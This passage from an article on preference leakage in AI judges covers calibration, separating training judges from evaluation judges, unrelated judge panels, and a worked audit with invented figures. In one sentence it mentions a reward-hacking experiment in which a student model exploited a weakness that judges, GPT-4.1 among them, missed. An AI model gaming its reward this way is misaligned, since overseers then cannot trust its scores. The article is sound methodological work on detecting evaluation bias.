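A single rationale that cites closing advice doesn't prove favouritism, because the advice may be good. A developer can see the pattern only by comparing judges. Suppose a related and an unrelated judge assess the same 300 answers, and the related judge cites closing advice in 35% of its rationales while the unrelated judge cites it in 10%. The developer can then delete the closing advice and run both judges again. If the student's score falls much further with the related judge, that judge was giving the advice extra credit.

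This only works if the rationale mentions the feature, and the cue-swap tests showed that it may not. A rationale can therefore help to find leakage, but a rationale that shows no sign of leakage is no evidence that leakage is absent.

### Calibrating the judge

Calibration leaves the judge alone and corrects its output. Automatic calibration estimates one overall bias from a held-out set of pairs and applies the same correction to every later verdict. Contextual calibration estimates the bias separately for each kind of case. Li and colleagues describe both methods only briefly and give no formula for the correction, but a simple version of the contextual method could work like this:

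1. Collect pairs that resemble those the judge will assess, each with one answer from the related model, and keep them out of the final test.
2. Have people pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Divide the pairs into groups, for example by subject.
4. In each group, compare the judge's probabilities with people's choices, and find the shift that makes the judge's errors equally common in both directions.
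5. When a new pair arrives, find its group and subtract that group's shift before reading off the verdict.

The shift works best on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because the corrected probability then stays between 0% and 100%. Suppose the judge gives the related model a 60% chance of having the better answer, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the shift for programming is 0.5, subtracting it gives −0.09, or 48%, and the verdict changes. If the shift for maths is only 0.1, the same 60% becomes 58% and the verdict stays the same.

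Leakage was much stronger in programming than in maths, so a single correction for both would take deserved wins from the student model in maths and leave it with undeserved ones in programming. That may be why contextual calibration did so much better. It doesn't explain why automatic calibration raised the bias from 17.8 to 20.7, since even a crude average correction should have helped a little. Either the held-out pairs were unlike the test pairs or the rise was due to chance.

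The paper doesn't specify whether the held-out pairs need human labels, but they do if the correction is to remove only favouritism. Without labels, the method can show only that the judge prefers the related model in, say, 65% of programming pairs. If that model's programs are in fact better, lowering the figure to 50% would penalise the model for their quality.

Those labels are expensive. In the earlier example, 200 labelled pairs gave a margin of about 10 points on Error Bias. Similar precision in each of six subjects would take 1,200 pairs. With 1,200 human verdicts, a developer could estimate to within about three points how often people prefer the related model, and wouldn't need the judge for that comparison. Calibration makes more sense when the same judge will score the same model family for months, or when it supplies training rewards. Even then, the developer has to repeat the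 labelling whenever the judge or the student changes much.

The method also needs the judge's probabilities, which many providers don't make available. It may work poorly with reasoning judges too. After writing an argument for an answer, a judge may give that answer a probability of 99%, which is a log-odds of 4.6, and a shift of 0.5 would not change the verdict. Running the judge several times and using the share of runs won by each answer might restore some of the uncertainty, at several times the price. Nobody seems to have tested calibration on a judge with a long reasoning trace.

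### One judge for training, another for evaluation

An easier approach is to choose judges that are less likely to favour the candidate. The first rule is that the judge used to train a model shouldn't also be used to evaluate it.

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to models that rank children's stories by how well they fit a culture. Each request named a child's age, a moral and a culture, and a generator wrote several stories for it. One example request asks for a story about generosity in an Arab setting. In a weak story, a boy eats hummus in the desert and gives someone a high-five. Software that matches keywords tends to rank this above a better story, in which the host insists, the guest refuses three times, and the host serves more lamb.

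The researchers trained their ranking models on one judge's scores of stories from 1 to 5. They used a second judge, from another model family, only to evaluate the results, not to train the models, decide when to stop training, tune prompts or settings, or choose between versions of a model. A developer who trains twenty versions and keeps the one the evaluation judge scores highest selects for that judge's preferences, even if none of the training examples came from it.

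The researchers also kept all the stories for one request in the same part of the data, so that no ranking model could train on some of them and be tested on the others. They compared the models only on stories for which both judges had returned a valid score. Otherwise a ranking model could look better because a judge had failed to score some difficult stories.

When the separate evaluation judge scored them, a small, fast ranking model clearly outperformed its larger teacher model. The larger model may have picked up more of the training judge's peculiarities, which did not raise its score with the evaluation judge. A developer can check for this by having both judges score the model before and after training. If the average score rises by 1.2 points with the training judge but only 0.3 with the evaluation judge, most of the gain may be specific to the training judge.

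The design by Nahhas and colleagues prevents the model from learning directly from the judge that evaluates it, but they overstate this by calling the design leakage-free. Two model families can share training text, and a second judge may miss the same weakness as the first, as GPT-4.1 did in the reward-hacking experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### Leaving relatives off the panel

Using several judges makes the result depend less on any one of them. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a framework for ranking models on a user's own task without labelled data. A pool of models writes the test questions and reference answers, answers the questions, and scores the answers. No judge may score a model from its own vendor family.

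The researchers argue that the mix of judges matters more than their number. If three judges from one family all add half a point to long answers, the average is still half a point too high. If one judge adds half a point, another subtracts half a point and a third is neutral, the errors cancel. They report that preferences for length did vary this way across their panel, but a habit shared by every vendor's models wouldn't cancel however many vendors took part.

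Dropping related judges makes scores harder to compare if it leaves candidates with different panels. Suppose judges A, B and C give average marks of 6, 7 and 8 to answers of the same quality. A candidate related to A is marked by B and C and averages 7.5. An equally good candidate related to C is marked by A and B and averages 6.5. The one-point gap comes entirely from differences in the judges' strictness. When comparing two candidates, a developer can avoid this by using only judges unrelated to both, or by subtracting each judge's usual mark before averaging.

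Excluding judges from the candidate's vendor also isn't enough to prevent preference leakage. Vicuna doesn't come from OpenAI, so a rule based on vendors would let GPT-4 judge it. The rule has to cover the models that wrote a candidate's training data, and preferably those models' own teachers. It should also cover any model that wrote the questions, rubric or reference answers. In *CoEval*, models from the pool write these, and a judge unrelated to a candidate may still favour it if the judge compares answers with a reference written by a model related to that candidate.

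The framework can also weight judges by how well they agree with the rest of the panel:

*weight of judge j* = (*j*'s average agreement with the panel) / (sum of these averages over all judges)

Weighting judges by their agreement with the panel needs no human labels and is good at finding broken judges, such as one that answers at random. Apartsin and Aperstein report that a version which also gives more weight to questions that separate the candidates ranked thirteen models with a 0.95 rank correlation to their true order. The method works badly when the majority is wrong. Suppose three judges favour one student model's style and each have an agreement score of 0.8 with the panel, while a fourth judges the answers on their merits and scores 0.4. The fourth judge's weight drops from 25% to 14%, which makes the panel's favouritism worse. Agreement is a reason to trust judges only when their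 errors are independent, so a developer should check the weights against some human labels before using them.

### What unrelated judges can't rule out

Few companies publish their training data, so a developer who finds no link between two models can usually report only that none is known. Even a provider may not know the full history of its own model.

A program that identifies a model's teacher from its answers could help flag or correct suspicious verdicts, as Li and colleagues suggest, but their own classifier only had to choose between three known data generators. A real candidate may have learned from a model outside that list, or from several models at once, and the classifier would still pick one of the three. Its output can justify leaving a judge off the panel, but it doesn't prove where the candidate's training data came from.

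Judges from unrelated families can also make the same errors as the student model, and adding more model judges won't solve this. An answer key, an executed test or a person who knows the subject might catch the errors these judges miss.

### A worked audit

The numbers in the following example are invented. A company has trained a small open model on 20,000 answers written by provider A's model. It wants to know whether this student model is better than its current chatbot, and whether it can keep using A's model as its judge, as it always has.

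The company lists the base model, training data and data generator of both candidates. The student's base model comes from provider D and its training answers from A. The current chatbot's base model comes from provider E, and staff wrote its training answers. Neither base model's developer has disclosed its pretraining data, so the company records it as "unknown". Customers wrote the 600 test questions and staff wrote the rubric, so no model related to a candidate shaped the test.

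**Choosing the judges.** Providers A, D and E are all related to one of the candidates, so the company picks one model each from providers B and C as unrelated judges. It adds A's model as the related judge to check how far the company's usual scores can be trusted, but doesn't use that model's verdicts to decide about the chatbot. All three judges get the same prompt, see no names, and reason before giving a verdict. Before running anything, the company decides that a gap of five points or more between related and unrelated judges would matter.

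Each of the three judges compares the answers to all 600 questions in both orders, which makes 3,600 judgements. The student gets 1 for a question if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the verdict changes.

| Judge | Student's win rate |
|---|---|
| A (related) | 62% |
| B (unrelated) | 54% |
| C (unrelated) | 52% |

**Compare the win rates with a margin.** The unrelated judges average 53%, nine points below the related one. All the judges saw the same questions, so the company subtracts the unrelated judges' average from the related judge's result on each question. The 600 differences have a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.48. The 95% margin is

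1.96 × 0.48 / √600 = 0.038

The gap is therefore 9 points, give or take 4. It's too large to be chance and exceeds the company's threshold. The unrelated judges' 53% has a margin of about 3 points, so the student may be slightly better than the current chatbot or no better.

**Comparison with human judgments.** The gap doesn't show which judges are wrong, so the company draws 200 of the questions at random for people to judge. Two people pick the better answer to each without seeing any verdicts, and a third settles their disagreements. People prefer the student in 104 cases and the current chatbot in 96. In the table, a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as half an error, and the last row averages B and C.

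| Judge | Wrongly picks student | Wrongly picks chatbot | Error Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (related) | 36 of 96 | 16 of 104 | 22 points |
| B and C | 27 of 96 | 25 of 104 | 4 points |

Each Error Bias has a margin of error of about 12 points. A's judge favours the student, while the other two judges show no clear preference. People preferred the two candidates almost equally often, so mistakes in the human labels can't explain much of A's score. Such mistakes could have explained more of it if one candidate had been far better.

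**Finding the cause.** In 41 questions, A's judge chose the student in both orders while B's and C's both chose the chatbot. An employee reads A's rationales for these questions and finds that 24 praise a short summary at the end of the answer. The company deletes the closing summaries from all the student's answers and reruns the judges. The student's win rate falls from 62% to 57% with A's judge and from 53% to 52% with B's and C's, so the summaries explain about half of the gap. They probably came from A's training answers, but to show that, the company would need to train a second student on another provider's answers to the same prompts.

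**Report the result.** The company keeps the current chatbot for now, because the student's lead is too small to justify the change, and it stops using A's judge for models trained on A's answers. Its report gives the figures that another team would need to disagree:

Two judges with no known link to either model preferred the student in 53% of comparisons (95% interval 50–56%). They compared answers to 600 questions in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as half. People preferred the student in 52% of 200 cases (45–59%). A judge related to the student's training data preferred the student in 62% of comparisons and favoured it more than people did. The pretraining data of both base models is undisclosed.
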